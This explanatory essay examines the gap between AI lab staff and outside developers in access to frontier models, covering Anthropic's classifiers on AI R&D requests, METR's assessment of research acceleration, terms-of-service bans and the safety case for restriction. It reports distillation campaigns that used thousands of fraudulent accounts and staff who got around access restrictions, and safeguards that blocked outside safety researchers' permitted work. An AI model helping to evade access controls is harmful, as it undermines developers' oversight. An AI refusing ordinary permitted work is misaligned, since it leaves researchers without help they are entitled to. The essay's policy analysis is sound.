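# Unequal access to AI research capabilities: a lab's own staff and outside developers

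## What it means to reserve AI research capabilities for insiders

Some companies that build AI models let their own staff use those models to speed up AI research, while outside developers get a weaker model, a later one, or none for the same work. In June 2026, for example, an engineer at Anthropic and a developer at another firm might both have wanted help with a pretraining pipeline, the software that feeds data to a new model during the first and largest stage of its training. The Anthropic engineer could ask Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model the company had trained at that time. The outside developer could ask Claude Fable 5, which had the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) but extra safeguards. One safeguard was a classifier, a separate AI system that flagged requests in restricted categories, including building pretraining pipelines for frontier models.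 In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Developers using the programming interface got, by default, a refusal with a reason attached.

Anthropic set out these rules in its *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the two models, as revised on June 11. Anthropic does not say outright that its staff work without the limit. This is an inference from its report that it used Mythos 5 extensively in its "day-to-day research and engineering" before the release. Critics immediately drew the same conclusion. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, complaining that the company was allowing itself "to use their top model for frontier AI research" while hindering others.

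In this debate, insiders are the staff of the company that built a model, and outsiders are everyone else who might use it, including rival developers, academics and independent safety researchers. The access gap is the difference between what insiders and outsiders can do with the company's models at a given time.

### How models take part in AI R&D

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produce better AI models, including the design of training runs, training infrastructure and chips. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting results and choosing what to try next.

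Models took over much of the engineering first. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. A more informative measure is a test that Anthropic repeats with its new models, in which the model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. When Anthropic reran the test on identical hardware, Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, made the code about 4 times as fast on average, and Mythos 5 made it about 70 times as fast.

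Models were weaker at research judgment than at engineering work. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview (the predecessor of Mythos 5) above the human's choice in 64% of cases. Because the sample included only moments when the human had chosen badly, the figure does not show that the model beats researchers in general. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI assistance had, in total, sped up its progress by well under a factor of two, with the gains concentrated in carrying out engineering work.

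Anthropic also uses classifiers to restrict Fable 5's help with cybersecurity and advanced biology, because a customer could use the answers to harm third parties. Help with AI R&D raises a different worry because it contributes to building another AI model. When a company's staff use its newest model for this work, that model helps build its successor, which can then help build the model after that. In the system card's original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved on his blog, Anthropic justified the limit on AI R&D help by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development".

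This loop makes a head start more valuable than in most industries. If a better model speeds up development of the next one, whoever has the better model first can also build its successor sooner. How strongly this effect compounds is an empirical question. As of June, Anthropic saw progress continuing along its existing trend line, with no further acceleration.

A developer that blocks help with frontier AI R&D continues to do that research itself, and some of the people it turns away are its competitors. This differs from blocking help with biological weapons, which the developer has no plans to build. The developer's stated reason may be sincere. Anthropic, for example, says it worries about speeding up developers who would build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". But a rule written purely for commercial advantage could look much the same to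 outsiders.

### Five sources of an access gap

A classifier is only one way a gap in access can arise. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from late June 2026, lists five, starting with the one its author expected to matter most.

| Source | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-release | The company never sells its best model, or sells it only to chosen partners | In late June 2026 the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price |
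| Deployment lag | Staff get the model first and customers get it later | Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos 5 before the release on June 9 |
| Safeguards | Customers meet refusals and other limits that do not bind staff | Fable 5 passes a request about a pretraining pipeline to Opus 4.8 |
| Cost and rate limits | Customers cannot afford, or may not run, as much work as staff do | A university group has work for a hundred AI agents and money for five |
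| Elicitation | Staff can train or equip the model further for their own tasks | A lab fine-tunes a model on its own code, while a customer can only write prompts |

Deployment lag seems harmless when successive models are close in ability, and it mostly was until the spring of 2026. The argument that it will get worse is based on the ratio of insiders' uplift to outsiders' uplift. Let U(T) be the uplift from the best internal model at time T, that is, how many times faster people work with it than without AI. If outsiders lag by δ, their uplift is U(T−δ), and their handicap is the ratio U(T)/U(T−δ). This ratio stays constant as long as uplift grows exponentially at a steady rate. If uplift grows faster than that, the same lag puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage every month.

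*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with projections from the AI Futures model, a forecasting model of AI progress, assuming outsiders lag insiders by three months. When insiders work 2.8 times as fast as they would without AI, outsiders work perhaps 2 times as fast, a ratio of 1.4. When insiders work 84 times as fast, outsiders work 9 times as fast, a ratio of about 9. At the last stage, with AI beyond human ability, the figures are 1,700 and 84, a ratio of about 20. These numbers depend entirely on the forecast and, as the post acknowledges, probably overstate the gap for safety groups, because much of their work gains less from AI than software development does.

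The post's author was less worried about safeguards, having not seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals blocked their work, and thought identity checks would solve the problem if it came up. But one commenter called the cybersecurity safeguards a "huge issue" for research on AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it cannot be trusted. Another commenter, a researcher at the strategy group Forethought, reported being blocked "reasonably often" during about five days with Fable 5, on work that mostly involved reviewing documents and thinking problems through. A handful of comments cannot establish how common this is, but they weaken the case for treating safeguards as a minor obstacle.

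Cost is the one source of unequal access that money can fix, at least in principle. If labs sold their best internal models without a markup, philanthropists could pay for outsiders' use even as prices rose, according to the post. This assumes that labs would have chips to spare even as other uses for those chips become more profitable.

Elicitation techniques are ways to get the most out of a model. According to the post, reserving them for insiders should do little harm, since a model tuned for a lab's own tasks should do well on similar tasks elsewhere. According to one reply, the harm depends on whether outsiders are using the model to get work done or studying the model itself. Researchers who study a model may need to fine-tune it, inspect its internal workings or write the beginning of its answer, and ordinary customer access may allow none of this.

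### Three groups of outsiders

"Outsiders" covers people with quite different claims. Rival developers want the model to build competing ones, and Anthropic's safety argument is about them. They object on grounds of fairness and competition. They also need access less in one respect, because they have their own models, which is partly why *Model access for third-parties* leaves them aside.

Independent safety researchers and evaluators have a stronger claim to access. They test models for dangerous abilities, develop methods that labs later adopt, and track how fast the field is moving. If insiders speed up and these researchers do not, outside scrutiny falls behind what it is meant to examine. A commenter from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, wrote that permanent exposure to the Fable 5 safeguards "would be pretty bad for our ability to measure AI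 R&D". The forum post uses "outsiders" mainly for this group and others who try to make the arrival of advanced AI go well, and proposes giving them the same access as a lab's staff.

The general public has little use for help with a pretraining pipeline, but it has an interest in knowing what the most capable systems can do and in not leaving that power with a few firms. Broad release serves both interests, though disclosure without release might too. Governments have leverage over the labs that nobody else has.

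Someone who trains and publishes AI models is a scientist and, on a strict reading, also a competitor. One example is Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models and most recently led work at the institute AI2. Goldman reports that he told his followers in June that the loss of access to cutting-edge models for his work was "appalling". A classifier that receives only the text of a request cannot reliably distinguish a scientist from a competitor.

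### The contractual ban on competing models

Long before the classifiers of 2026, AI companies used contracts to try to keep rivals from profiting from their models. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* calls the broader approach structured access: the developer keeps the model on its own computers, sets rules for its use, monitors customers and cuts off those who break the rules. OpenAI ran its early language model GPT-3 this way.

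The large developers all have rules against using their services to compete with them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, forbid customers to build a competing product with Claude without Anthropic's approval, and the ban expressly covers using Claude "to train competing AI models". OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 forbid customers to use output to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except under what the terms call a "Permitted Exception". An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bars customers from using its services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

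Anthropic presented its June classifiers as a way to enforce this older contractual ban, but the ban depends on whether the customer is building a competitor, while the classifiers respond to subject matter, such as distributed training infrastructure or AI chip design. An academic who builds a small pretraining pipeline to study it may therefore comply with the contract and still lose access to the stronger model for that task.

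The contract is a weak barrier to determined rivals, because the company has to notice a breach before it can act. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of under 700 per account. The aim was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

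Even a company that catches someone breaking its terms of use may have a weak case in court. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably protects neither a model's outputs nor its weights, so it is unclear what the company is licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer. Courts in some American jurisdictions refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright doesn't protect. The terms also bind only those who agreed to them, so a third party who trains a model on outputs that a customer posted online has not breached them. Henderson and Lemley think bans on competition are even less likely to be enforceable than bans on harmful use, because they may be void under antitrust law or other public policy doctrines. When they wrote, in December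 2024, no developer had done more than suspend accounts.

The remedies are modest too. Anthropic can suspend a customer who breaks the rule and ask a court to order the customer to stop. But its terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, a small sum compared with the value of a frontier model. OpenAI has a similar cap but lifts it for wilful misconduct, which would presumably include a deliberate campaign of copying.

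Customers who want to comply often cannot tell what the rules allow. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared five providers' terms and found them so uneven, and in places so vague, that researchers have to guess what the company intended. A ban of this kind may therefore discourage a cautious academic more than a competitor with thousands of false accounts. Anthropic gave much the same reason for adding a technical barrier, saying it wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

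A developer that goes beyond the contract in this way, like anyone judging its policy, needs to know how far ahead its staff are and whether the safety argument for holding others back is sound. It then has to choose between restricting certain requests in a released model and keeping its strongest model in-house, and decide what access to give outside safety researchers. The policy also has to comply with competition law and be fair, and its effect will depend on how rivals respond.

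## Measuring how far insiders are ahead

An access gap consists of a capability gap and an uplift gap. The capability gap is how much better the best internal model is than the best model outsiders can use. The uplift gap is how much faster insiders do research with their model than outsiders do with theirs. A much stronger internal model may help a company little if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs to finish. A slightly stronger model could save them a lot of time if it is the first one they trust to run an experiment overnight.

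Most published figures compare a company with its own past, not with outsiders. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as it used to without moving twice as fast as everyone else, because outsiders use AI too.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team from METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict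 reviewed that person's work.

METR worked from records and interviews. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, headcount, staff surveys and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. An evaluator can use that date to place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. For a model that is later released, the date also gives the deployment lag.

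Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the result went against METR's expectations, which makes it less likely that those expectations biased the result. Summaries tend to leave out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

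Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers", and it has the same worry about giving outsiders full help with AI R&D. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say where its conclusions depended on them, but readers still cannot check the central judgment, which is a problem for oversight as well as measurement. Even the redacted evidence may not settle the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.

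Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.

### AECI and the rate of progress

The main public evidence for the doubling comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to merge many benchmarks into one scale, so that researchers can compare models even if those models took different tests. The index assigns each AI model *m* a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. It then looks for the values that best reproduce the scores:

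score of *m* on *b* ≈ σ(*α*<sub>b</sub> × (*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The scale has no natural zero, so calling one model 10% more capable than another is meaningless. We can instead compare the number of points between two models, or the number gained per year.

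METR compared the yearly gain in Anthropic's AECI scores before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions, for example about the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

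The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would have inflated the 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the 1.4 less reliable.

An outsider with only the public models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz notes that the public scores fit a single jump when the first Mythos model arrived, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible. The shape of the curve is still open to dispute. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart under several assumptions. One version had a jump at Mythos and then a slope 1.63 times the old one. Another started the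 new trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give the model time to affect research, and gave 1.69. dprkay tentatively concluded that the current rate is about double, but that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

All these estimates get harder to make as models improve. Near the top of the logistic curve, a large gain in capability barely changes the score, so benchmarks that models have almost solved give little evidence of which of two strong models is better. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this state. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's later survey of public models, likewise warns that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". This makes an access gap especially hard to measure, because the internal models are usually closest to the maximum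 score.

### Converting a score gap into months

Someone deciding how long a company may hold a model back needs to know the gap in time rather than points. In a policy proposal, Jacob Brinton puts the average gap between internal and public models at about 5 AECI points. Before the acceleration, scores rose by about 15.5 points a year, so a 5-point gap represented roughly 4 months of progress (5 ÷ 15.5 years). At 1.9 times that rate, the same gap represents about 2 months.

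METR's chart supports the faster figure. dprkay gives its current trend as 29 points a year, which makes 5 points worth 2.1 months. Dividing 29 by 1.9 also gives an earlier rate of about 15.3, close to the 15.5 used above. The range of possible answers is still wide:

| Pace compared with the old rate | Points a year | Months of progress in 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no acceleration) | 15.5 | 3.9 |
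| 1.1 (lowest alternative estimate) | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 (lower end of the interval) | 23.3 | 2.6 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 29.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.8 (upper end of the interval) | 43.4 | 1.4 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative estimate) | 45.0 | 1.3 |

Which row to use depends on whose progress is being measured. Anthropic's own best model was as good as today's public one an estimated two months ago. A rival still improving at the old rate would need about four months to gain the same 5 points. Faster progress inside Anthropic therefore makes the gap look smaller when it is measured by Anthropic's rate of progress, even though the rival is as far behind as before.

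A rule that fixes the delay in months has the opposite problem. If a company always releases its models three months after its staff get them, outsiders who were about 4 points behind at the old rate are about 7 points behind at 29 points a year.

Converting a score gap into months is accurate only if progress is steady and a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If most of the gap came from one jump between model families, dividing it by the average yearly gain would give a misleading number of months. Evaluators also have to give both models the same tests, with comparable tools and computing budgets, or the gap will partly reflect differences in testing.

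An average gap can also hide a lot of variation. On METR's chart, dprkay found two internal models with the same dates as public ones and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. The gaps were only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. Presumably the gap grows between releases and shrinks when a new model comes out, so a policy judged by the average gap could still leave outsiders far behind just before each release.

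Even an accurate number of months would describe only the capability gap. A steady rise in AECI goes with exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as dprkay notes, so a few points may determine whether a researcher can hand over a whole experiment or only part of one. The uplift, or how much time this saves, depends on how the researcher works.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

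METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

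AI was still mainly helping people with their research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is among the redacted material, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

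A rival explanation is that a new training method caused the change. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), points out that the pace of frontier progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason before answering. That speedup was mostly at OpenAI. Anthropic's trend steepened by a similar factor about a year later, and the change is visible even in the ordinary Epoch index. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to have caused the earlier change, so if they caused the later one, it is odd that the two look so similar. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reasoning training later.

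METR's view of late 2025 is compatible with this explanation, but METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Future scores should help settle the question. A one-off improvement in training would produce one bend followed by a straight line, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors.

How much outsiders would gain from access to the internal model depends partly on what caused the acceleration. If it came mostly from AI assistance, the model is a large part of the company's advantage, but if it came mostly from a training method that rivals already use, access would help outsiders less than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

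### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's own test is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in its research. A test of pace can give a warning before AI can replace researchers altogether. The argument in the company's February 2026 risk report lacked such a warning. Anthropic argued there that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D was very low. In its review, METR objected that AI could add to the danger by substantially speeding up AI R&D well before fully automating it.

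METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not shown it. It said the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the company's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

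By August the threshold was much closer. Anthropic said in its new risk report that AI assistance was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR made its own calculation from one leading indicator in the private version and got 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

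In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its larger assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy.

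Whether the company has passed the threshold depends partly on what it compares its current pace with. METR's doubling compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, while the August report compared it with how fast the company would be moving without AI. Suppose that progress has doubled and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, Anthropic would now be moving at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. If AI's share stayed at 80%, total acceleration would have to reach about 2.7 before AI's part alone amounted to a doubling. The true effect of AI is probably somewhat larger, because Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI in the earlier period. These differences are small next to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, however. The company might have crossed the threshold in July or might still be approaching it, which makes the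 threshold a poor trigger for a precise rule.

### Staff surveys and lines of code

It is easy to ask researchers how much faster AI makes them, but their answers are unreliable. In a trial with AI tools from early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source developers to use AI on tasks in their own repositories. The developers thought AI was making them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. Models have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date. The trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time.

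METR (2026) ran its own survey on AI use and described respondents' difficulty with complex quantitative questions as the most severe problem with the method. It asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of people's work, since the two can differ. For instance, someone may use AI to quickly produce many extra charts that aren't worth much.

Even accurate answers about individual productivity would overstate how much AI speeds up the company's work as a whole. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Suppose half of a project's time goes to hands-on work, which AI makes 12 times faster, and half goes to waiting for training runs. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 = 0.54 of the original time, a speedup of about 1.8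 times. Even if the hands-on work took no time, the project would only be twice as fast.

The wording of the question also matters. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity among staff using a Mythos model. In response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposed a stricter way to understand such a claim. By this standard, AI makes staff four times as productive only if Anthropic would be indifferent between its present arrangement and one in which every technical employee had no AI but could do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the gain was that large.

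Counting lines of code avoids relying on self-reports, but the value of a line is uncertain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, examined what Anthropic's reported eightfold rise in merged code would imply if each line were as good and as concise as before 2025. Under standard economic assumptions, every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' total effective output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

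Anthropic's own estimate around that time was well under a factor of two for overall progress. The two estimates may be compatible, because a researcher's output can grow faster than the company's progress if computing power is scarce. But Kwa's figure also depends heavily on its assumption about quality. If agents write longer code for the same job, or write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the eightfold rise represents much less research.

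### OpenAI's account of its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how members of the company's research organisation used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own. By mid-August, these agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human staff's total working time.

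This does not mean that OpenAI's research was going three or four times as fast. An hour of an agent's time may achieve more or less than an hour of a researcher's, and several agents may work on parts of the same task. OpenAI warned that the pace of progress would probably increase less than such measures, and gave no overall figure for the speedup.

Its other data are more informative about what the agents can do. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help fell, and one team stopped holding office hours, apparently because researchers were asking agents for help instead. The number of experiments per researcher also rose,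 but OpenAI's computing power had grown considerably too, so agents cannot account for all of the increase.

Cost alone could create a gap between insiders and outsiders. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is at least $150,000 a year for the median researcher and $1.75 million for a researcher in the top tenth. OpenAI presumably pays less than this to run its own models, but an academic group with access to the same model would have to pay the full price and might be unable to use it in anything like the same way.

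In August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The restriction created something close to a natural experiment. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to make up about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips, but the data do not show how much progress they lost by doing so, which would be needed to measure the value of access.

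OpenAI's figures cannot confirm or contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, because they measure different things. It is also unsafe to apply the 1.9 to OpenAI, which, if nostalgebraist is right, had its own change of pace a year earlier and has not had a second. A regulator who used Anthropic's figure to set a delay for every developer would be assuming that they all use AI equally well and have similar bottlenecks.

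### Comparing insiders with outsiders directly

A company could measure how much its internal model helps its staff by running a version of METR's developer trial. It would randomly assign comparable research tasks to staff using either the internal model or the public one, with the same tools and spending limits, then compare the time taken and the quality of the results. A third group could use the public model with an ordinary customer's safeguards and budget. The difference between the first two groups would show the advantage of the stronger model, and the difference between the second and third would show how much the other restrictions hinder outsiders.

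Such a trial would work best for tasks lasting hours or days. It would probably miss much of the benefit of trying more ideas over several months, and any advantage that builds up as one model helps to develop the next. It would also need to be repeated with each major model. Anthropic's estimate rose from well under two in June to just below two in August.

Between trials, the company could track the gap by recording when each model reaches most of its staff and when outsiders get it, along with how the staff's and outsiders' models score on the same tests. These records would not reveal how the company trains its models, so there is less reason to redact them than to redact estimates of algorithmic progress. Before the work starts, an outside evaluator could agree with the company on which records it must publish. The evaluator could also keep the right, as METR did, to say when a conclusion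 depends on something readers cannot see.

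## Testing the safety case for restriction

However far ahead a company's staff are, the company still has to explain how holding everyone else back makes the world safer. Anthropic gave its reason for the June limit in one paragraph of the system card, which points to Section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February. It did not spell the argument out step by step in either place, but the argument seems to need four premises:

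1. The model substantially speeds up AI R&D.
2. Some of the developers who would use it for that work have weaker safeguards than the company that built it.
3. Denying them the model slows them down.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more than the research and products that the restriction delays or prevents.

The worry is proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more developers. In Section 6.1, Anthropic lists three ways it may be speeding up its rivals, none of which is direct help with AI R&D. Rivals can distil its models, they can learn its methods from leaks or by studying what it releases, and its commercial success draws more investment and chips into the industry. The June card extends this worry to a model that does some of a rival's engineering. The card originally made the connection by mentioning that recent models could accelerate their own development, but Anthropic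 dropped that phrase when it revised the card two days later.

Anthropic says it is uncertain how severe the risk is. In February it said it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development "increases or reduces risks overall". Faster progress leaves less time to improve safeguards and to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments and the public to adapt. But Anthropic thought speed might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. It might make advanced AI more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less prone than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It might also make advanced AI more likely to arrive before computing hardware becomes so plentiful that progress could suddenly jump.

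A company this unsure can still justify a precaution that does little harm. The case for the limit therefore depends heavily on how much harm it does and whom it actually slows.

### How much the model would speed up outsiders

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz noticed a tension in Anthropic's position when it introduced the limit. Anthropic held that Mythos 5 fell below its own safety policy's threshold for dangerous automation of R&D, yet considered the same ability dangerous enough to keep from rivals.

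The two positions are compatible. As METR pointed out earlier, AI could add to the danger well before it fully automates research, which is a reason to take precautions below the official threshold. But the same reasoning applies inside the company, and Anthropic placed the limit only on outsiders.

The first premise is stronger now than it was in June, because METR has since found acceleration at Anthropic. It is less clear how much a particular outsider would gain. A developer with thousands of chips and its own training code could probably use the model much as Anthropic does. A university group would gain less, because it can't afford to run many of the experiments that the model makes easier to set up. The premise is therefore most plausible for large developers, some of which have strong models of their own.

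### Substitutes for the restricted model

A restriction slows a developer only by the difference between the restricted model and the best substitute. One substitute is Opus 4.8, which Anthropic provides for flagged requests. Anthropic tested how much each model could speed up the code for training a small model. Mythos 5 made the code about 70 times as fast, Opus 4.8 about 33 times and the older Opus 4.7 about 51 times. A training run that originally took 100 hours would take 1.4 hours with Mythos 5's code, 3.1 with Opus 4.8's and 2.0 with Opus 4.7's.

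Even this gap may exaggerate the difference in ability. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvement and judged the result good enough, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. A user who kept telling it to continue might close part of the gap. But the test covers only one well-specified task, and Mythos 5 could have a much larger advantage on work that a weaker model can't finish at all.

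OpenAI and Google can use their own internal models, but other outsiders had no equal substitute in June. An Anthropic product executive told Goldman that the new model scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models. Mowshowitz judged Fable 5 the best public model, although he expected OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to remain better at some tasks. An advantage like this lasts until a competitor releases a comparable model. If the competitor publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

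The restriction probably matters most to developers who can train models near the frontier but don't yet have one as good as Fable 5. Suppose that such a developer would work 1.5 times as fast with Fable 5 as without AI, and 1.3 times as fast with the best substitute. A project that needs 12 months without AI would take 8 months with Fable 5 and 9.2 with the substitute, so the restriction causes a delay of about five weeks. If the substitute makes the developer 1.45 times as fast, the delay is only about eight days. These numbers are invented, but they show why restricting access to a very useful model can achieve little.

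### Whether the restricted developers are less careful

Anthropic's phrase about other developers, "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", is weaker than a claim that they are less careful. Neither the card nor Section 6.1 compares their safeguards with Anthropic's.

Most observers thought the company had Chinese developers in mind. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interprets the policy as a response to rivals, "especially in China", and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic later named foreign adversaries as the main target. But the classifiers respond to a request's subject, so they also stop developers in the United States and Europe. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) observes that the strongest backlash came from Western researchers.

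According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These frameworks describe the tests and protections a company intends to adopt as its models improve. They are weak evidence of what the company actually does, but they make it hard to treat everyone outside Anthropic as careless.

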